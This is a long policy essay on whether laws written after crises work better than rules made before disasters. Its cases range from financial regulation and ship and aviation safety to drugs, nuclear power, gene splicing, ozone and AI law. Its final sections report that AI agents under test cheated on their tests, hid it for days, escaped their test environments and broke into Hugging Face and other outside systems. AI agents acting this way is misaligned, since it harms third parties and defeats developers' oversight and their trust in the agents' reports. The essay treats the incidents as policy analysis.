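John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, accepts that reform laws often contain flaws, but argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that anyone who waits for a calmer moment will usually get no law at all. Like Wilson, he thinks a well-organised industry normally gets its way against a scattered public, in this case investors. A crash briefly gives politicians a reason to organise the investors. Afterwards the industry recovers its influence, regulators apply the new law with less and less conviction, and legislators start to cut it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He thinks the weakening of the law usually removes its flaws fairly quickly, so hasty drafting does less damage than Romano fears.

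The history of Sarbanes-Oxley partly supports his view. Its most expensive requirement, in section 404, makes companies assess their own financial controls and makes an outside auditor check the assessment. According to Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, Michael Oxley, one of the Act's two sponsors, later admitted that Congress had rushed the law and said he would have given smaller companies more flexibility. Congress and the regulators then provided some of that flexibility by exempting many small and newly listed companies from the auditor's check and, in 2007, letting auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas.

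*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 research papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It found that the Act's costs had been substantial, especially for small companies, but had fallen as regulators changed how they applied it. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, though the Act couldn't be firmly established as the cause, and the overall balance of costs and benefits remained unclear. These findings are much less damning than Romano's description of the Act as "quack" governance. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, had reached a similar view, calling the Act unevenly drafted but apparently useful.

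Exempting small companies may have weakened their controls, though it saved them audit fees. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year a company lost its exemption. Among 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts, 73 per cent of the exempt ones reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 per cent of the others. The sample was small and not representative, so the difference is only suggestive.

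Coffee's confidence in the downward half of the curve is harder to accept. An industry that has regained its influence will attack the rules that cost it most, and there is no reason those should be the badly drafted ones. Coffee (2018) himself suggested that stress testing might have been the most useful part of the Dodd-Frank Act, and noted that Congress had already rolled it back.

Not everyone in an industry wants the rules gone. In September 2026 the SEC was planning to ease some of the audit rules adopted after Enron, and American accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees they stood to lose (Umesh, 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*). This fits Romano's idea of a ratchet.

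### Laws with an expiry date

Romano wants laws passed in a crisis to expire unless Congress renews them. She doesn't ask legislators to wait, because she thinks it unrealistic to expect members of Congress facing an election to do nothing in a crisis. In her 2005 article she considered having the SEC review Sarbanes-Oxley after three or four years, but she doubted that an agency would often recommend giving up its own powers, so she preferred a panel of outside experts. In a later version, described in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), the law would lapse after five or six years, and Congress could set criteria at the start for judging it. Romano would also let regulators waive requirements so that they could try alternatives on a small scale.

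Supporters of expiry dates point to the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of its most disputed surveillance powers were set to expire, and two law professors whom Blackman quotes, Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein, praise this for forcing a debate once the panic had passed. The debate changed little at first, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. In 2015 the power behind the bulk collection of Americans' phone records came up for renewal, which guaranteed critics a vote, and Congress ended the collection. It did so only after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, and his leak helped the critics win.

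Congress can also keep extending a temporary measure, as it has with the ban on most rules to protect space passengers.

If Coffee is right about politics after a crisis, automatic expiry would also favour the industry, since the vote on renewal would come when the public had stopped paying attention, and the law's opponents would win by blocking renewal. A compulsory review with no automatic repeal would avoid this. It would produce the evidence Romano wants, though Congress could ignore it, as she thinks it did in 2002.

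### Lifeboats and flying hours

Haste can also lead legislators to choose the most visible remedy for an accident over the most useful one. The liner *Titanic* had lifeboats for only about half the people aboard when it sank in April 1912, and about 1,500 died. Reformers demanded boats for everyone. While Congress was considering what became the Seamen's Act of 1915, the manager of a Great Lakes shipping company warned that the extra weight on their upper decks would make some lake steamers "turn turtle", or capsize.

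On 24 July 1915 the excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled over beside a wharf in the Chicago River with about 2,500 people aboard, and 844 died. Three weeks earlier its owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts, and nobody tested how the ship would behave with them. The transport historian George Hilton argued in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995) that this extra weight, which he put at about 15 tons, finally made the ship capsize.

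Hilton may well be right that the new boats and rafts were the last straw, but the *Eastland* was already dangerous. It had nearly capsized with a full load of passengers in 1904. The crew kept it upright by pumping water in and out of ballast tanks, which were almost empty as people boarded on the morning of the disaster. The 2,500 people aboard weighed about 175 tons, assuming 140 pounds each. That was more than ten times as much as the new boats and rafts, and many of the people were on the upper decks. The lifeboat requirements in the Seamen's Act didn't take effect for American ships until November, though the owners were evidently preparing for stricter rules.

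The way inspectors set passenger limits may have done as much harm as the weight of the lifeboats. They allowed a ship to carry more people if it had more lifesaving equipment, so owners who added boats could also take more passengers. The *Eastland* is therefore a poor argument against lifeboats, which are still compulsory, but it shows the danger of fixing one visible fault without checking the effect on everything else, especially after a warning.

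A more recent rule is less closely connected to the accident that prompted it. On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The captain had responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it. In 2010 Congress required airline co-pilots, like captains, to hold the highest grade of licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Co-pilots had previously needed as few as 250. But the Colgan captain had about 3,400 hours and the co-pilot about 2,200. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended better stall training, measures against fatigue and better checks on pilots' records, but not a higher minimum number of hours.

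The rule's defenders can answer that the captain had only about 600 hours when Colgan hired him in 2005, so under the later law he would have started there with much more experience. They also point out that American airlines then went almost 16 years without another crash on that scale, until the collision over the Potomac. But the same Act also led to new rules on stall training and fatigue, so nobody can tell how much of that record is due to the 1,500-hour requirement.

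Studies of new pilots at regional airlines give some reason to doubt that flight hours are the right measure. Pilots hired after the rule took effect in 2013 needed extra training more often than those hired before. However, the researchers came largely from universities with flying programmes, which have an interest in showing that a degree can replace flight hours. Airlines were also hiring faster by then, which may explain some of the difference. Legislators probably chose hours more because they are easy to write into law and count than because of any evidence about the crash.

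### The drugs that nobody developed

A law can also prevent the harm it was written for but do too much harm in other ways. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this for the drug law that Congress passed in 1962 after thalidomide. He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. On that basis he projected about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced about 16. He found little sign that most of the missing drugs would have been useless, and he calculated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on medicines.

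The main objection is that he attributed the whole gap to the law. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in countries without such a law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which didn't yet require proof that a drug worked in the 1960s. During that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, which is a serious increase but much smaller than the sixfold rise in the raw American figures.

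Peltzman also assumed that doctors would soon stop prescribing drugs that didn't work. The FDA had experts review 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and eventually judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective, including some that had been on sale for decades.

### What stricter nuclear rules cost

Researchers have the same trouble finding a fair comparison for nuclear power. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected the construction costs of reactors in several countries, excluding interest. Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs rose from $600–$900 per kilowatt to around $2,000. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident eventually cost $1,800–$11,000 per kilowatt. Companies often had to redo finished work to meet new requirements, so some of the increase surely came from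 the regulatory response to the accident.

But badly managed projects take longer, and so were more likely to be unfinished in March 1979. Costs were also rising before then. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found in 1981 that plants completed in 1978 had cost more than twice as much, after inflation, as those completed in 1971. He attributed much of the increase to regulators tightening their requirements as the number of reactors grew. His findings suggest that regulation was already expensive well before the accident.

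Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers, and that safety rules only partly explained why containment buildings became more expensive. This weakens the case against regulation but doesn't refute it, because rules that require more inspections and paperwork also raise the cost of supervision. Delays were especially expensive when interest rates were high in the early 1980s, and demand for electricity had been growing more slowly than utilities expected. None of these studies put a value on the accidents that stricter rules may have prevented.

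### Deaths from closing reactors

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's reactors shut down and utilities bought imported fuel. Electricity prices rose, by up to 38 per cent in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) studied 21 large Japanese cities and found that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in these cities, which hold only about 28 per cent of the population, while the government attributes one death to radiation from the accident.

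The estimate is valid only if nothing else made the more nuclear-dependent regions diverge after 2011, which is a strong assumption for a country recovering from an earthquake and tsunami. It also covers the whole shutdown, which was only partly due to safety law, since local governors and courts also kept some reactors closed.

Germany closed eight reactors within months of Fukushima and passed a law to close the rest by the end of 2022. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to model which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and in a 2019 version of their study they estimated that the added air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. A 2002 law had already scheduled the reactors to close, and the government had postponed the closures only a few months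 before Fukushima. The estimate would be lower if the closures were compared with that earlier schedule.

Even if the true figures are half as large, the closures probably killed more people in each country than radiation from Fukushima will. Neither study shows that stricter reactor standards were a mistake. A government could have imposed them while letting the safer plants run, as the United States did.

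### Why some crisis laws last

Other crisis laws have worked well for decades. The safety review that Congress added to the drug bill after the elixir poisonings of 1937 helped keep thalidomide off the American market. Congress created federal deposit insurance in June 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, though the weakest had already closed.

Both laws followed a lot of preparation. Members of Congress had introduced about 150 bills on deposit insurance since the 1880s, and several states had tried their own schemes, most of which collapsed. The drug bill was more than four years old when Congress added the safety review to it. But the 2002 ban on auditors' consulting was also an old proposal, so age alone doesn't guarantee a good law. Working out how the proposal would operate seems to matter more. British officials had plans for reforming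 insolvency law before COVID-19, and Parliament rushed a version through in 2020. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* judges the result disappointing, because officials had decided what to add without working out how it would fit the existing law.

It also helps if legislators leave the details to an expert body. In 1938 Congress told drug companies to send the FDA evidence of safety but didn't list the tests, so the FDA could ask for better ones as science improved. The supervising inspectors of steamboats could revise their common rules after 1852. By contrast, the FAA can give pilots some credit for military or university training but can't replace the 1,500 hours with a better test, because Congress put the number in the statute.

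Finally, the laws that lasted have usually needed amending. Deposit insurance encouraged some banks to take big risks, since their depositors no longer had much reason to care, and in 1991 Congress told the insurer to charge riskier banks more. If Congress had judged the scheme in 1990, during a wave of bank failures, it might have concluded that the 1933 law was a mistake.

Nobody seems to have compared the quality of laws passed after crises and in calm years on a common scale. Romano's evidence that crisis laws contain more regulation doesn't show whether they are better or worse, because a law can regulate too little as well as too much. Calm doesn't guarantee a good law either, since Parliament passed the Bubble Act during a boom.

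## Where rules came first, and why

Governments have sometimes made safety rules before a disaster. The United States licensed civil reactors before any had a serious accident, and it began to regulate flying in 1926 largely because the industry asked it to. Rules also came early for gene splicing in American laboratories, ozone-depleting chemicals, and human embryo research in Britain.

### Recombinant DNA

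Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting genes out of one organism and joining them to the DNA of another. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object that the virus might cause cancer in people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

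In 1973 scientists learned of an enzyme that made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms. In July 1974, although nobody had evidence of harm, a committee under Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with one such virus, SV40, and that the available information showed no change in their cancer rates.

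In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the work. They argued for three days. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits they might face and suggested that the Secretary of Labor could end up writing the rules for their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause.

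The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of precautions, matched to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating. High-risk work required airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. The two upper levels also required weakened bacteria or viruses that could hardly grow outside the laboratory. Scientists were to put off the most dangerous experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs. The scientists at the conference wanted to start with strict standards and change them as they learned more.

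The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. It issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, again with four levels of containment. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH by then, preferred guidelines to a law because they were easier to revise. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their funding. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, but Congress passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In January 1979 the NIH eased the rules for *E. coli*, after experiments had produced no harmful effects.

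Critics objected that scientists were regulating themselves. Berg had chosen whom to invite, and the activist group Science for the People wrote to the conference that the public should take part in the decision. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH had a conflict of interest because it paid for the work it regulated. The Atomic Energy Commission and the FAA had similar conflicts. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy argues that the meeting may have made it harder for scientists to consider public concerns around the world. However, *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) concludes from the first guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves.

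The scientists also left out deliberate misuse. Matthew Cobb of the University of Manchester writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the organisers chose to keep biological weapons off the agenda. A treaty banning such weapons took effect a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But it provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in its weapons programme despite having joined the treaty.

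The NIH guidelines worked partly because most researchers depended on a single funder. Scientific agreement restrains researchers less without that kind of pressure. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, although scientists broadly agreed that nobody should attempt this yet. China made the practice a crime only afterwards, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026).

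Not everyone trusted the NIH guidelines. On the day they came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban on the research, which would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The city later let the research continue under its own rules. University scientists resented such local laws, but biotechnology companies and their investors came to like them because they were predictable. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, this is why towns around Boston passed more of them even as people became less afraid of the research.

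### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chemicals called CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because the chemicals hardly react with anything. For the same reason, CFCs survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer and cataracts, but nobody could identify a patient whom CFCs had harmed.

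The chemical industry resisted regulation for about a decade, with mixed success. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were already available and many shoppers had stopped buying the cans. The ban did not cover refrigerators or foam, where manufacturers had no easy replacement for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely.

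In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported what became known as the ozone hole: springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Governments already had somewhere to negotiate, because the United Nations Environment Programme had been running ozone talks for several years.

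In 1986 DuPont began supporting international limits on CFCs. It expected more American rules anyway, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. It knew which chemicals would probably work as substitutes, but it said they would take about five years to bring to market and that it needed regulation to make the investment worthwhile. Popular accounts often say, wrongly, that it already had substitutes ready to sell. The Reagan administration generally disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing and supported a strong treaty.

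In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Poorer countries got ten more years. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. In 1990 the members decided to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Countries have since cut ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98 per cent from 1990 levels. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that acting from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

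The ozone hole complicates the claim that these rules came first. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole played little part in the talks because nobody had yet proved what caused it. But the hole surely added to public pressure on governments. The limits came after scientists had measured serious damage to the ozone layer, but before anybody could count the people it had hurt.

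### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived outside the body, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos in a laboratory, and scientists wanted to study the ones that patients didn't need. People disagreed about whether such research was right, though hardly anyone feared an accident. No law covered the research.

In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In its July 1984 report, the committee proposed that an independent authority should license fertility clinics and embryo research, and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation should be a crime. It chose 14 days because the first trace of the future spine appears at about day 15. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual. Warnock knew that other limits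 were defensible, but she wanted a number that anyone could check.

Three of the Warnock committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and many politicians agreed. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned it. The bill ran out of time, but it alarmed scientists. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body within months, and researchers and patients began to campaign for the committee's plan. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which created the licensing authority and adopted the 14-day limit.

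The limit was easy for scientists to accept because nobody could then keep an embryo alive that long. They first came close in 2016, when they kept embryos alive for 13 days, and some have since asked for a longer limit.

Two treaties also restricted activities that hardly anyone was ready to pursue. In 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on a continent where nobody had found anything valuable enough to fight over. In 1991, its members agreed to ban mining there before any mining had started. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit but not missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on such missiles and had little use for bombs in orbit.

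### Known early, regulated late

Many hazards that people recognised early stayed legal for decades. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, describes 14 of them. It dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, when a British factory inspector reported that the dust was harming workers. Britain limited the dust in some factories in 1931 but did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. The 14 also include CFCs, even though many people admire their regulation as an example of early action.

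A second volume, published in 2013, covers leaded petrol. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. Doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public too. The maker suspended sales, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol only in the 1970s.

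These two hazards help to test six conditions that might make early rules possible.

| | Early evidence of danger | Few people or firms to regulate | Gain for those regulated | Affordable substitute | Expert body | Moral unease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Theory | Yes | An end to the pause | Weakened bacteria | Yes | Some |
| CFCs | Theory, then measurements | Yes | Rules for competitors too | For some uses | Yes | Little |
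| Embryo research | None | Yes | Protection from a ban | Not needed | Partly | Strong |
| Asbestos | Sick workers | No | None | For some uses | Yes | Little |
| Leaded petrol | Dead workers | Yes | None until the 1970s | Alcohol, at a higher cost | Yes, but weak | Little |

Evidence of danger doesn't explain why some rules came early and others late. It was much stronger for asbestos and leaded petrol, which governments regulated late, than for recombinant DNA, and embryo research shows that moral unease can lead to early rules without it. Having few companies to regulate wasn't enough either, since only a handful made the lead additive. Nor was having experts in government who knew about the danger, as they did with both asbestos and leaded petrol.

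The condition that best fits these cases is whether those being regulated had something to gain from the rules. Molecular biologists wanted to get back to work, embryo researchers feared a ban, and DuPont did not want to face American rules alone. The makers of asbestos and leaded petrol would only have lost a profitable product. The later history of leaded petrol also fits. From 1975 American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to clean exhaust fumes, and lead ruins a converter, so a powerful industry now needed unleaded fuel.

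This pattern is only suggestive, since it rests on five cases that are well known because rules came unusually early or unusually late. Timing may also explain part of the pattern. Biologists and embryo researchers had no large business to protect when the rules came, whereas asbestos was already in ships, factories and houses. Collingridge made this point when he argued that a technology is easiest to change while it is new. CFCs were also in wide use by 1974, and limiting them worldwide took 13 years and required the largest producer to change its mind.

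### Do early rules chase false alarms?

Critics of precaution, including Wildavsky, argue that governments that act on early warnings will often regulate harmless things. The European Environment Agency asked industry for examples while preparing its 2001 volume and received none that it considered suitable. For the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that had been described as overreactions, mostly from a few books by critics, including one by Wildavsky. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

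| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The critics had listed damage to the ozone layer as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classified it as a real hazard. Besides swine flu, the false alarms led to warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

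Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier study of the same 88 cases labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. That could explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

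Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner could settle as either real risks or false alarms, four were false alarms, or one in eight. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise to 36 out of 64, more than half. The lists also weren't a fair sample of early rules, since critics had picked the cases they thought worst. And the method can't detect a rule that costs far more than it is worth, because it counts even a tiny risk as real. Hansen and Tickner show that many supposed false alarms were real risks, but not how often early rules are mistaken.

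Recombinant DNA research isn't among the 88 cases, although it is a better candidate than many of them. The rules for *E. coli* were probably stricter than necessary, but the NIH was able to ease them within three years. The swine flu programme was harder to reverse. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December 1976 after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by then.

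## AI so far: which events have produced rules

The European Commission proposed the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Ursula von der Leyen had promised a law on AI in July 2019, before she took office as the Commission's president. A Dutch scandal later strengthened the case for the law. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. But the Commission had already set out the main idea, stricter rules for riskier uses, in a white paper in February 2020.

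The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. AI for hiring, credit or policing generally counts as "high-risk", and its makers must test it, document it and make sure people can oversee it. The first proposal said almost nothing about general-purpose models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU scrambled to cover them once generative AI had taken off. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue and can require them to withdraw a model.

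That safety regime for frontier AI was set up before any disaster of the kind it guards against. Taken literally, the AI executive's forecast to Stuart Russell was therefore wrong, though the Commission has had its powers for only four months and nobody knows how strictly it will use them.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and it also wanted to reduce the burden on European business. Dagher found that governments tend to loosen financial rules during a boom, and the EU has likewise loosened these AI rules during a boom, before they had applied to anyone.

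### California and New York choose disclosure

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further than any state law since. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with mass casualties. The state could have sued developers who did not comply.

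OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it judged models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. It would have covered a large model doing trivial work but not a small one making critical decisions. He also wanted better evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with the bill's author that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

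Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. During that year, Bommasani and colleagues had favoured this kind of rule in an expert report Newsom had asked for.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It is similar to California's law but stricter in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a state office will oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban.

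Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the move from liability to transparency in state bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047. CSIS sees a similar consensus forming in other countries around published safety plans. Like the post-Chernobyl duty to warn neighbouring countries, these rules impose little burden. A developer that already writes safety plans loses little by publishing them, and it can still release whatever it likes.

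The federal government, meanwhile, was moving away from regulating AI. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Congress then considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal.

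### Deaths of minors and fake nude pictures

Laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners, followed deaths. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued that October. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his suicide.

New York had already passed a law requiring companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to help. California followed in October 2025 with SB 243, which also requires regular reminders to children that they are talking to a machine and lets injured people sue. On the same day, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that might have kept many chatbots away from children.

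The deaths happened one at a time, and the public learned about them largely from lawsuits. Their political effect was more like that of an exposé than that of an air crash. Each family could name a victim and a company, and their lawyers could quote the conversations. Other states have since taken up the subject. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, state legislators now concentrate on chatbots and automated decisions about people.

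Fake sexual images led to binding rules too, including a federal one. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether or not AI made them, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and some children in photographs. European legislators responded with a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which are meant to prevent harms whose victims are harder to picture.

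### A new model changes minds in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the American debate afterwards, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). Companies can refuse, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but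 still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Krueger expects leaders to act on a danger once they understand it. Mythos is probably the best evidence for his view so far, because a capability changed official policy before an accident did, although the resulting policy was a request rather than a rule.

Members of the House were already working on a firmer measure, and in early June they published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework on frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful overall as written because it would have overridden so many state laws.

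### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In mid-July 2026 it reported that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said its own unreleased models were responsible for the break-in, which happened while the company was testing their cyber skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

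Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own. Roughly 1,200 of them, he said, joined an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack an offshoot of that larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

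According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar events.

Nobody died in any of these incidents, and whether they were near-misses depends on what else might have happened. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, told the senators that these were "our warning shots" and that people might be less lucky next time. A more comforting view is that the agents were only trying to pass a test, and that within weeks investigators had reconstructed what they did. Dillon's research suggests that people usually prefer the comforting view of a near-miss,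 but this time OpenAI, the company at fault, rejected it. A spokesperson called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised better security and monitoring.

OpenAI's admission also settled within about a week whether AI had been responsible, a question that Elmore and the MIRI researchers feared would take a long time to resolve.

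State law was less well prepared. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the privacy and technology think tank FPF, explains that the California and New York definitions of a reportable incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. A break-in that injured nobody might therefore be reportable only because the agents had tried to hide what they had done. The federal draft did not require actual harm, but it omitted the deception provision.

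### What Congress did next

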